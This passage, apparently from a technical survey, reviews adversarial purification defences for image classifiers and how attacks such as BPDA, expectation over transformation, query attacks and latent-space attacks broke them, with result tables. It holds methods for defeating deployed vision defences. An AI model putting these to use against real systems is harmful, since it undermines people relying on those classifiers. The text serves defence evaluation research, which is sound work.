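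The identity function is a poor approximation of a purifier that redraws much of the image, so Räber and colleagues also trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate each compression model. In the HiFiC test, BPDA reduced accuracy to 32.2% with the identity function and to 8.0% with the U-Net, close to the 6.7% of the white-box attack. Training the U-Net requires only the purifier's outputs, so keeping HiFiC's gradients secret would have done very little to protect the system.

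### Averaging over random draws

When the purifier is random, a single image can receive different labels on different runs. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average behaviour. Let r stand for the random draws, so that the purifier computes g(x, r). The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(g(x, r))] = E[∇f(g(x, r))],

where E is the average over r. At each iteration, the attacker runs the purifier several times with fresh draws, computes a gradient for each run, averages them and updates the image. If the draws are independent, averaging 20 gradients leaves about 22% of the noise in a single one, at 20 times the cost.

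One of the nine defences from 2018 resized and padded each image at random. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said an attack over many more random patterns was computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the system mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. For purifiers that are both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

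### Checks for masking

An attack may fail because the purifier is robust or because the attack is weak. Raising the limit on the perturbation helps to distinguish the two. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy stays high, the attack is not working properly.

Another check is to run the attack for more steps. Räber and colleagues did this with the compression model CRDR at 4/255 and measured 36.1% accuracy after 10 steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, so accuracy had nearly levelled off. At 16/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 1.3%.

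An attack with less information should not outperform one with more. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists several warning signs: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks that beat white-box ones, and random sampling that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, showed one such sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

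The same test shows some gradient masking in ELIC, a compression model without the realism training of HiFiC. With ELIC in front of a ResNet-50, accuracy at 8/255 was 9.0% under an attack using ELIC's true gradients and 5.0% under BPDA with a U-Net, so the approximate gradients produced the stronger attack.

An evaluator can also replace the purifier's gradients with random numbers. If the attack works just as well, the original gradients carried no useful information. Räber and colleagues used this test to confirm gradient masking in the Hyperprior codec.

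Plotting the loss around an attacked image is a more direct way to check for masking, because PGD follows a smooth surface more easily than a jagged one. The standard deviation of the surface was 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 with CRDR at a low realism setting, and 0.32 with CRDR at a high one. Realism here means how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches that of natural images. The purifier made the surface rougher, but raising the realism did not make it any rougher. This supports the claim by Räber and colleagues that masking does not explain the extra robustness of high-realism models.

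Passing these checks does not prove that a purifier is robust. An attack may reduce accuracy to zero at a large perturbation budget and still miss most of the adversarial examples within a small one. *Obfuscated Gradients* also advises running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images, reporting either one alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who chooses the right attack for each image reduces it to 0%.

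### Query attacks and random purifiers

A query attack needs no gradients from the purifier, so gradient masking alone does not stop it. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the system's confidence in each class and tries to reduce the margin between the true class and its closest rival. The attacker compares the scores of two slightly different images to find which direction of change reduces that margin. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. Both attacks query the whole system, so the attacker need not know that it includes a purifier.

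Guo and colleagues argue that a single fixed purifier is a weak defence against such attacks because consistent answers let the attacker learn from every comparison. Their analysis also suggests that a transformation that shrinks differences between images can help a gradient-estimating attack converge faster, but it does not by itself show that the attack will find an adversarial example within the budget.

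PuriDefense adds randomness by dividing each image into patches and sending each patch to an encoder chosen at random from a pool of encoder-decoder purifiers. Each patch passes through only one encoder, so a larger pool does not increase inference time. Because the choice is random, two queries usually go through different combinations of purifiers. If a small change to the image shifts a score by 0.001 but a change of purifiers shifts it by 0.01, most of the difference the attacker measures comes from the purifiers.

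Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Square Attack at 8/255. DISCO, the fixed purifier in the comparison, rebuilds each pixel from features of its surroundings.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 200 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 26.6% | 0.9% |
| Spatial smoothing | 76.4% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DISCO | 86.3% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 77.1% | 64.1% | 60.5% |
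| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 77.5% | 67.3% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 84.6% | 81.5% | 78.7% |

After 200 queries, the system with DISCO was less accurate than the one with no defence. A system that used only random noise, with no generative model, kept most of its accuracy. Much of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from randomness rather than better purification.

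A purifier's test results depend as much on the choice of attack as on the defence. An undefended classifier still had 72.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries of HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, so high accuracy against it at this query limit is only weak evidence that a purifier works.

The theory behind PuriDefense assumes that a larger pool contains more varied purifiers, but Guo and colleagues could not measure that variety directly. An attacker could also repeat each query and average the answers, much as in EOT. This multiplies the number of queries, which matters more for a paid online service than for a model on the attacker's own computer. The results stop at 2,500 queries, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve with more.

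### Exact gradients through long purifiers

BPDA can attack a long purifier without differentiating through it, but its approximation can be too poor to reveal the purifier's weaknesses. Computing the exact gradient instead normally means keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) avoid this with gradient checkpointing in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

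During the forward pass, MEFA saves only the image and the random noise at each step, and moves them out of the graphics processor's memory. During the backward pass, it loads the last saved image, reruns one step, computes that step's derivative and multiplies it into the gradient. It then discards the intermediate results and does the same for the step before. Graphics memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier runs, while computing time roughly doubles. In one comparison, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, but MEFA handled 1,500.

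Du and colleagues also changed how they count successes against random purifiers. Some earlier evaluations stopped as soon as a single random run gave the wrong label, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. MEFA saves the attacked image, purifies it 50 times and classifies it by the average output. When Du and colleagues applied this test to DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% that DiffAttack's designers had reported. Earlier evaluations could therefore overestimate robustness because their gradients were too weak, or underestimate it because they counted successes too generously.

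The table compares earlier figures with those from MEFA's exact-gradient attacks, all for L∞ perturbations. The energy-based purifier uses a network that scores how natural an image looks, and changes the image in 1,500 small, noisy steps to improve that score.

| Purifier and test | Earlier robust accuracy | With exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Purifier with a discrete diffusion model, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.7% | 35.3% |
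| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |

Another earlier attack, which runs fewer denoising steps to save memory, had already produced part of DiffPure's drop on CIFAR-10. It brought accuracy down to 50.6% when Du and colleagues repeated it with their own success count. They also retrained the energy-based purifier's network with a smoother activation function, so the figure for that purifier may not hold for the original. The purifier's steps follow gradients, so an attack that differentiates through them needs second derivatives, which vanish with the original activation. The retrained version had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, so most of the fall comes from the better gradients, but nobody successfully ran the full-gradient test on the original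 network.

The samples are also small, with 510 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. Sampling error alone could shift the ImageNet figures by eight or nine percentage points either way.

BPDA did especially badly against DiffPure. With the identity replacing the purifier in the backward pass and 20 random draws per step, it left 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PGD with exact gradients left 41.8%. An evaluator who took BPDA's failure as evidence of robustness would have put robust accuracy at more than twice the upper bound found with PGD.

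A single-pass autoencoder is short enough for an attacker to differentiate through with ordinary backpropagation. A purifier that searches its latent space by gradient descent is closer to the energy-based purifier, because each step of the search computes a gradient and an exact attack has to differentiate through all of the steps.

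## Purifying by searching the latent space

In the flat example, one matrix multiplication found the nearest point on the manifold. That isn't enough for a GAN's generator G, so the purifier has to search for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to the input. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) introduced the best-known purifier of this kind.

### The search in Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues train a GAN on clean images only. To purify an input x, Defense-GAN then works as follows:

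1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each code, take L gradient-descent steps that reduce the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Choose z*, the code with the smallest remaining distance.
4. Give the picture G(z*) to the classifier f.

Each step of the search is

z_next = z_now − α · (gradient of ‖G(z_now) − x‖² with respect to z),

where α is the step size. The weights of G stay fixed and only the code changes.

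The random restarts are necessary because the distance has many local minima. A search that begins at a code for a 3 may settle on the 3 that best overlaps an input image of an 8, even though a much better match exists elsewhere. On MNIST, the number of restarts greatly affected accuracy.

Increasing L, the number of search steps, improved accuracy on clean digits. On digits attacked with FGSM, however, accuracy fell once L passed a certain value, because a long search starts to reproduce some of the perturbation. The generator's range evidently includes images that carry part of the perturbation, so the defence depends partly on stopping the search early. Samangouei and colleagues concede that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

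Their theoretical argument covers only clean images. If the generator is large enough and its output distribution converges to that of the data, the expected distance from a natural image to the nearest generated one goes to zero. Clean images should then pass through almost unchanged, and the classifier should not need retraining. They hypothesised that the search also removes perturbations, and tested this by experiment.

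They also flagged an input as adversarial when the leftover distance ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeded a threshold. This worked well for large perturbations when L and R were large, but it could not catch very small perturbations without many false alarms.

### What the first tests found

The tests used L = 200 and R = 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The L∞ budget was 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. The table gives the range of accuracies over four classifiers. RAND+FGSM takes a small random step before the FGSM step. In the substitute attack, the attacker trains another network on images that the target has labelled, then runs FGSM on that network. The adversarial training in the last column used FGSM examples.

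| Attack | Dataset | No defence | Defense-GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | MNIST | 2–33% | 96–99% | 6–79% |
| White-box RAND+FGSM | MNIST | 2–18% | 94–99% | 14–91% |
| White-box C&W (L2) | MNIST | 3–14% | 92–99% | 1–28% |
| Substitute FGSM | MNIST | 21–80% | 88–94% | 11–98% |
| White-box FGSM | Fashion-MNIST | 8–14% | 63–90% | 14–80% |
| White-box RAND+FGSM | Fashion-MNIST | 9–13% | 66–89% | 12–70% |
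| Substitute FGSM | Fashion-MNIST | 21–51% | 37–59% | 26–78% |

The substitute attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy more than white-box attacks of the same type did, although the attacker knew less. For one Fashion-MNIST classifier, accuracy was 87.9% under white-box FGSM but between 47.9% and 58.6% under FGSM computed on a substitute. These results were already a sign of gradient masking.

Samangouei and colleagues took their white-box results as evidence of robustness. They argued that gradient attacks are difficult because the attacker has to backpropagate through all L steps of the search. They reported that one MNIST classifier kept 94.7% accuracy under FGSM with L = 25 and 98.8% with L = 200. But accuracy would also rise if the longer search made the attacker's gradient less useful without making the classifier more robust.

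Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. For a fifth classifier, attacked with FGSM examples made on a substitute model, accuracy was 88.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 51.3% at 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognise the clothing at 0.3.

### The first break

*Obfuscated Gradients* used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the search. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports that this attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%.

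For the remaining 55%, the projection might have removed the perturbations, or BPDA might have been too crude to find ones that would survive it. BPDA's usual substitute, the identity function, is a poor approximation of a search that redraws the whole image.

### Attacking from inside the generator range

Jalal and colleagues settled the question by searching codes instead of pixels. Their general attack looks for two codes, z and z′, whose pictures are nearly the same but receive different labels:

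maximise loss( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

Here ε is the attacker's L2 budget and η is the furthest an input may lie from its reconstruction before the system rejects it. The limit 2η + ε is the sum of three maximum distances. A real image x is within η of its reconstruction G(z), the attacked image x′ is within ε of x, and x′ is within η of its reconstruction G(z′). If η is 1 and ε is 1.5, the two reconstructions can be at most 3.5 apart.

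Every successful attack on the purifier therefore corresponds to a pair of codes that satisfies this limit, but not every such pair corresponds to a successful attack, because neither picture has to be near a real image. Jalal and colleagues call the attack "overpowered" partly for this reason and partly because it covers the worst result that an imperfect search could return. If even this attacker found no damaging pair, the purifier would be safe, but the attack reduced a simple search-and-classify defence to 0% accuracy.

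This kind of attack works even if g always finds the exact nearest picture in the generator's range. A picture G(z′) that is already in the range is its own nearest point, so g(G(z′)) = G(z′) and the system outputs f(G(z′)), as it would with no purifier. The attack succeeds if G(z′) is within the budget of a real image and f mislabels it. Similarly, projection onto a flat subspace leaves a perturbation that lies inside the subspace unchanged.

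The attacker does not have to differentiate through the L search steps either. Finding z′ requires gradients only through G and f, which are ordinary networks, so the gradient masking caused by the search loop no longer matters. An imperfect search hinders the attacker more than a perfect one, since it may return a neighbour of G(z′) that f labels correctly.

Jalal and colleagues broke Defense-GAN with a one-code variant of the attack. A fair test has to start from a given test image x, so they searched for a single code whose picture lay within the budget of x and fooled the classifier. They also added random noise of a fixed length to the picture and maximised the average loss over that noise, as in EOT. The noise presumably stands in for the small errors of the real search. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% with the Defense-GAN settings used in *Obfuscated Gradients*, and to 5% with the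 settings Defense-GAN's designers recommend.

The budget was an L2 distance of 0.0051 per pixel. As Jalal and colleagues write the formula, this allows a total distance of 4.0 over the 784 pixels of a digit. That is well above the 1.5 they used to test their own classifier, but less than half of the 8.4 that an L∞ budget of 0.3 permits.

Their remedy was to train the classifier on the pairs that the attack finds, alternating with ordinary adversarial training, so that nearby pictures in the generator's range receive the same label. On MNIST with an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy under white-box attack was 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training. The method needs a generator only during training, but it loses the main advantage of a purifier because every classifier needs retraining. It also depends on a good generator. A poor one requires a larger η, which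 makes the classifier treat pictures as equivalent when they may differ.

### Training the classifier with the decoder

The attack works because an ordinary classifier's label may not match what the decoder generates from a code. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this mismatch by attaching a classifier to a VAE and training them jointly, as described earlier, with the decoder and the classifier taking the same code as input.

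For an image x with label y, training maximises

ELBO(x) + 8 · log(probability of y given the code).

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the usual training objective of a VAE. It rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. This penalty makes the code encode the class.

The purifier searches for the correction e that maximises ELBO(x + e), where x is the suspect image, rather than searching for a code directly. It keeps every value of e within the purification budget. The defender runs this search using PGD with a new objective. For colour images, the purifier takes 32 steps with a budget of 8/255. It runs 16 such searches from random corrections and keeps the best result.

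Because of the joint training, an attack on the classifier also tends to change the reconstruction, which gives the search an error to correct. On MNIST, when an attack caused a digit to be classified as a 2, the decoder tended to output a 2 as well. The reconstruction no longer matched the input, and reducing the mismatch moved the image back towards its true class. With a plain autoencoder, attacked digits still produced normal-looking reconstructions, so the mismatch gave little sign of the attack. On CIFAR-10, with reconstruction error as the test-time objective in both cases, a system based on a plain autoencoder kept 0.7% accuracy under BPDA, while one based on a VAE kept 43.0%.

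The table gives results for the full method at an L∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and the CelebA task is to classify the gender of a face.

| Dataset and encoder | Clean, before purification | Clean, with purification | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), small ResNet | 95.3% | 86.3% | 73.5% | 64.7% |
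| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 85.1% | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 72.4% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 16.9% |
| CelebA at 128×128, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 74.0% |

The AutoAttack figures come from an oblivious attack, while BPDA is adaptive. Yang and colleagues tried a second adaptive attack, which favours perturbations that already have a high ELBO and so leave the purifier little to improve, but it was weaker than BPDA. RayS, a query attack that uses only predicted labels, left 71.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50. BPDA reduced accuracy more than RayS did, so the warning sign from Defense-GAN is absent here.

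Neither adaptive attack differentiates exactly through the 32 purification steps. In the MEFA tests, the retrained energy-based purifier, which also follows gradients, did far worse under exact gradients than under BPDA. The 57.2% for CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower considerably.

The poor CIFAR-100 results fit the theory, since the method needs a good model of each class and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues started from an adversarially trained encoder on CIFAR-10, purification added little. Accuracy was 58.7% under AutoAttack without purification and 60.5% under BPDA with it, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

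The method is not model-agnostic, because the classifier is a small head on the VAE's own encoder.

### CMAP and the consistency model

*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CMAP, which keeps the classifier separate and replaces the GAN with a stronger generator. This generator is a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into a picture in a single step. The same noise always gives the same picture, so gradient descent can adjust the noise until the picture matches an input. This search would be very slow with an ordinary diffusion model.

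The noise serves as the code, but it has as many values as the image, so this latent space does not force the model to discard detail. Zhang and colleagues warn that too many search steps can make the output match the attacked image exactly. Defense-GAN has a milder version of this problem when L, its number of search steps, is too large.

Their answer is to optimise several codes at once and hold them to the distribution of noise that the model saw in training. For K codes, CMAP minimises

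average of [ |G(z) − x| − α · SSIM(G(z), x) ] + β · D.

The first part is the absolute difference between the generated picture and the input. SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how well the local structure of two pictures agrees. D measures how far the mean and spread of the K codes have drifted from those of the training noise. Setting β to zero, which removes D, greatly reduced robust accuracy, while making β ten times larger than the chosen value reduced both clean and robust accuracy. After 200 steps on CIFAR-10, the classifier labels all K pictures, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

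The table compares CMAP with DiffPure and GNSP on CIFAR-10. GNSP repeats DiffPure's noising and denoising in eight rounds. All three use the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and the perturbation budgets are measured in the L∞ norm.

| Attack | Budget | DiffPure | GNSP | CMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 90.3% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| PGD with EOT | 8/255 | 48.3% | 55.9% | 74.6% |
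| PGD with EOT | 16/255 | 13.3% | 21.1% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 78.7% |
| AutoAttack | 16/255 | 21.4% | 33.8% | 80.7% |
| BPDA with EOT | 8/255 | 82.3% | 88.5% | 83.5% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had 61.9% clean accuracy with CMAP purifying its inputs and 78.6% without it. Under PGD with EOT at 4/255, accuracy was 39.9% with CMAP and 28.6% with DiffPure.

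The AutoAttack rows cast doubt on these apparently strong results. Doubling the budget cut DiffPure's accuracy by two thirds but left CMAP's slightly higher. The small rise may be chance, since the tests used 500 images, but a working attack should have clearly lowered CMAP's accuracy. AutoAttack was probably not finding the perturbations that would fool CMAP.

The way Zhang and colleagues built the attacks supports this. They took the gradients from a simulated diffusion purifier, which adds noise and removes it, rather than from CMAP's 200-step search. With the noise level they chose for the simulation, PGD on CIFAR-10 fooled the whole system on 23.8% of images, while a higher level fooled it on 28.0%. They chose the lower level because it worked better against the classifier alone, so the reported accuracy is about four points higher than their best attack would have given.

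Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that standard attacks may not exploit CMAP's design. They also present the difficulty of computing gradients as an advantage, arguing that a perturbation cannot directly influence the search over codes. But the input x appears in the objective at every step, so changing x changes the codes the search finds. Making gradients hard to compute also does not protect against attacks that avoid using them, as Defense-GAN showed.

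They did design one adaptive attack, which starts from the codes CMAP finds for the clean image and adjusts them to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the CMAP objective low. They report that CMAP remains strongly robust to it. The attack resembles the one by Jalal and colleagues, except that it moves the generated picture back within the budget of x after generating it. This will usually push the picture out of the generator range, which gives the purifier something to remove again. The attack also measures the classifier's loss on the image it submits, not on the image that CMAP returns. A search for codes whose pictures already lie within the budget would be a harder test.

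CMAP is model-agnostic, and Zhang and colleagues ran it in front of five different classifiers without retraining them for the defence.

### CLIPure, which produces no image

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) works without a decoder. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. CLIPure adjusts the image embedding before this comparison, in ten steps, each meant to make it more typical of clean images.

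The two variants measure how typical an embedding is in different ways. CLIPure-Cos moves the embedding towards that of a phrase with no class name, "a photo of a", and uses their cosine similarity as a stand-in for likelihood. CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion model of image embeddings from the image generator DALL-E 2. Both adjust only the embedding's direction, because CLIP ignores its length.

Zhang and colleagues chose this space because their analysis suggested that purification is easier where attacked and clean inputs are further apart statistically. On 512 ImageNet images, that separation was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels. They measured it with attacks on plain CLIP, so the result does not show how large the separation would be if the attacker knew about CLIPure.

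The first results were unusually high. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 95.6% clean accuracy and 91.1% under AutoAttack, and CLIPure-Diff had 95.2% and 88.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding figures were 76.3% and 72.6% for CLIPure-Cos, and 73.1% and 65.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

Zhang and colleagues have since withdrawn these robustness claims in a correction to the paper. As with the energy-based purifier, an exact attack needs second derivatives. A default setting in their code stopped the software from recording the calculations needed for those derivatives. AutoAttack therefore ran without the full gradient, and the robustness it measured came from gradient masking.

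The corrected tests at 8/255 used the gradient-free Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos had 3.3% accuracy, about the same as undefended CLIP's 4.1%. CLIPure-Diff had 74.6% under the Square Attack but only 0.1% under BPDA, compared with 94.6% in the original BPDA test on CIFAR-10.

CLIPure-Cos did almost nothing. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the embedding, and the step size was so large that each step overshot its target and the next step moved the embedding back. After ten steps, the embedding was close to its original direction again. Clean accuracy was high because the classifier received nearly the same embedding as before.

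CLIPure-Diff draws fresh noise at each step, so its resistance to Square Attack may come largely from randomness, as in the PuriDefense experiments. The correction's summary still describes CLIPure-Diff as "exceedingly robust", but the BPDA result rules that out for a white-box attacker. The correction's comparison with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP is also doubtful. Their average clean accuracy over 13 datasets is nearly the same as plain CLIP's, although it was 12 and 19 points lower in the original tests, so the new test may not have loaded their trained weights.

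The original results also included a warning sign, as CLIPure-Diff was slightly more accurate at 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to random sampling and now attribute it to the missing gradients. They add that a query attack would have exposed the problem.

CLIPure works on many versions of CLIP without retraining, but only on models that classify by comparing image and text embeddings, so it is not model-agnostic in the sense used for the other purifiers. It also leaves the image encoder exposed, since the encoder processes the attacked picture before purification begins.

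## Purifying in one pass with autoencoders and variational autoencoders

The search-based purifiers find a code by gradient descent, sometimes over hundreds of steps. An autoencoder's encoder computes the code directly, so the purifier g needs only a single pass through the encoder and decoder.

### MagNet and its detectors

MagNet (2017) combines a purifier with a filter. The purifier, called the reformer, is an autoencoder trained to reproduce clean images. The filter consists of detectors that reject images the reformer probably cannot repair. Meng reasoned that the reformer can move a slightly perturbed image back to the data manifold, but that a heavily perturbed image is too far away, so the system should refuse to label it.

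One kind of detector measures the distance between an image and its reconstruction. Another runs the classifier on both and measures how much the class probabilities differ. The second kind can catch perturbations too small to raise the reconstruction error noticeably. Both kinds need only clean images, because Meng set each threshold to reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images for MNIST, and 0.5% or 1% for CIFAR-10.

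MagNet's autoencoders hardly compress their input. On MNIST, the narrowest layer of the reformer holds 14×14×3 = 588 values, compared with 784 pixels in the image. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers hold as many values as the image. A network of that size could learn to copy its input, so Meng added slight noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and trained the network to remove it. The resulting autoencoder is closer to a learned noise filter than to a projection onto a low-dimensional manifold.

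Against oblivious attacks, MagNet scored above 99% on MNIST in nine of ten tests and 92% in the other. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Without MagNet | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.05 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative attack, L2 budget 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
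| Iterative attack, L2 budget 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, L0 | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet appears to do better on attacked images than on clean ones, and to improve when the L2 budget doubles. This is because Meng counted an attacked image as a success if the system either labelled it correctly or rejected it, and larger perturbations are easier to detect. Its scores are therefore not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

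Meng accepted that a white-box attacker would defeat the defence and proposed hiding its parameters. To test this on CIFAR-10, Meng trained eight reformers together, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each image. A C&W attack made on one reformer reduced accuracy to almost zero if the system used the same reformer, but left it above 90% if the system used another. Choosing at random gave about 81% accuracy, as expected when the system picks a reformer other than the one attacked seven times out of eight.

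### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

The attacker in that test aimed at only one reformer at a time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed no more knowledge than Meng's grey-box attacker has, but aimed at many. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation δ that worked against all of them:

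minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (classifier loss, summed over reformers) + d · (detector loss, summed over detectors).

The classifier loss stops falling once the wrong class leads by a small margin, and the detector loss reaches zero as soon as an image passes. Neither loss therefore rewards fooling its target more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner also made their own detectors stricter than the real ones to leave a safety margin, then tested the finished images on a copy of MagNet whose parameters the attack had not used.

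| Dataset | Attack success on MagNet | Average L2 distance, no defence | Average L2 distance, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet increased the L2 distortion an attacker needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Even with this increase, the CIFAR-10 distortion is only about a quarter of the 1.74 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The attack also had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label for each image, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Autoencoders trained on the same data evidently share enough weaknesses that keeping their parameters secret offers little protection.

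### The objective of a variational autoencoder

Nothing in the training of a plain autoencoder controls how it arranges its codes. Two similar digits may have distant codes, and a point between two codes may decode to nonsense. A VAE imposes some order. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the code is a random draw,

z = μ + σ · (standard normal noise).

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which in full is

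ELBO(x) = average over z of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to x, p(z) is a standard normal distribution, and p(x|z) is the probability of the original image given the decoder's output. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from the standard normal. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of x because the log-likelihood equals the ELBO plus another KL divergence, which cannot be negative.

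For one number in the code, the KL term is

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The KL term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that held for every image, all images would have the same latent distribution and the code would carry no information about them. To encode information about an image, the encoder has to move the mean or shrink the spread, and both raise the KL term. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

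The average KL divergence over all images is an upper limit on the information the code carries about the image. A code of 32 numbers at 3.3 bits each carries at most about 107 bits, or one bit for every seven pixels of an MNIST digit. A code this small cannot fully preserve a noise-like pattern spread over 784 pixels.

The KL term limits how much information the code carries, but not which information. Specifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the code always has enough capacity to represent the wrong digit if an attacker steers the encoder towards it.

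Random sampling makes the latent space smoother. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the image from codes sampled around the encoder's mean, so codes within about one σ of each other decode to similar images. A perturbation that moves the mean by much less than σ then has little effect on the output. The encoder is the weak point, because a training objective that uses only clean images does not directly limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the mean, particularly when the changed image lies off the data manifold.

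Limiting how much information the code can hold blurs the reconstruction. Suppose the code no longer records whether an edge falls just before or just after a certain pixel, so that the pixel is equally likely to be black or white. Under squared-error loss, the decoder minimises its expected error by outputting mid-grey. The same averaging at many pixels blurs the whole image, and a classifier trained on sharp images may need the lost detail.

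### PuVAE and training on clean images

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, trained a VAE on clean images only, but gave both the encoder and the decoder a class label as an extra input. At test time the true class is unknown, so PuVAE tries them all:

1. Encode and decode the input x once for each class label, which gives ten candidate pictures for a ten-class dataset.
2. Measure the root-mean-square difference between x and each candidate.
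3. Pass the closest candidate to the classifier f.

This avoids the slow search in Defense-GAN, although the number of passes grows with the number of classes.

The results depended heavily on the balance between the two terms of the VAE objective. When reconstruction had more weight than the KL term, the encoder placed attacked digits in unlikely regions of the latent space, and the decoder produced strange shapes. With ten times as much weight on the KL term, the decoder produced a typical digit of whichever class it was given, even if the input showed another digit. This setting gave the best accuracy under attack. Training also included a heavily weighted third term, the error of a separate classifier on the reconstructions, to help the decoder produce recognisable members of each class.

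PuVAE classifies the input when it chooses the closest candidate. If the decoder draws a typical 3 whenever it receives the label 3, f only recovers the label that PuVAE chose. An attacker who knows about PuVAE can therefore ignore f and try to bring the input closer to the wrong candidate than to the right one. If the candidates stayed fixed, a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of r could change the gap between two distances by at most 2r. At the L∞ budget of 0.3 that Hwang and colleagues used on MNIST, 2r can reach 0.6, on a scale where an all-black and an all-white image are 1 apart. The attacker can also change the outcome by changing the candidates, because they depend on the input.

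Hwang and colleagues did not try such an attack, and generated all their adversarial examples against the undefended classifier. The table gives the range over two classifiers for each dataset, at a perturbation budget of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.06 for CIFAR-10. Iterative FGSM is closely related to PGD. The MagNet column gives results for the reformer alone.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | MagNet reformer | Defense-GAN | PuVAE |
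|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 12–29% | 27–72% | 85–86% | 81–88% |
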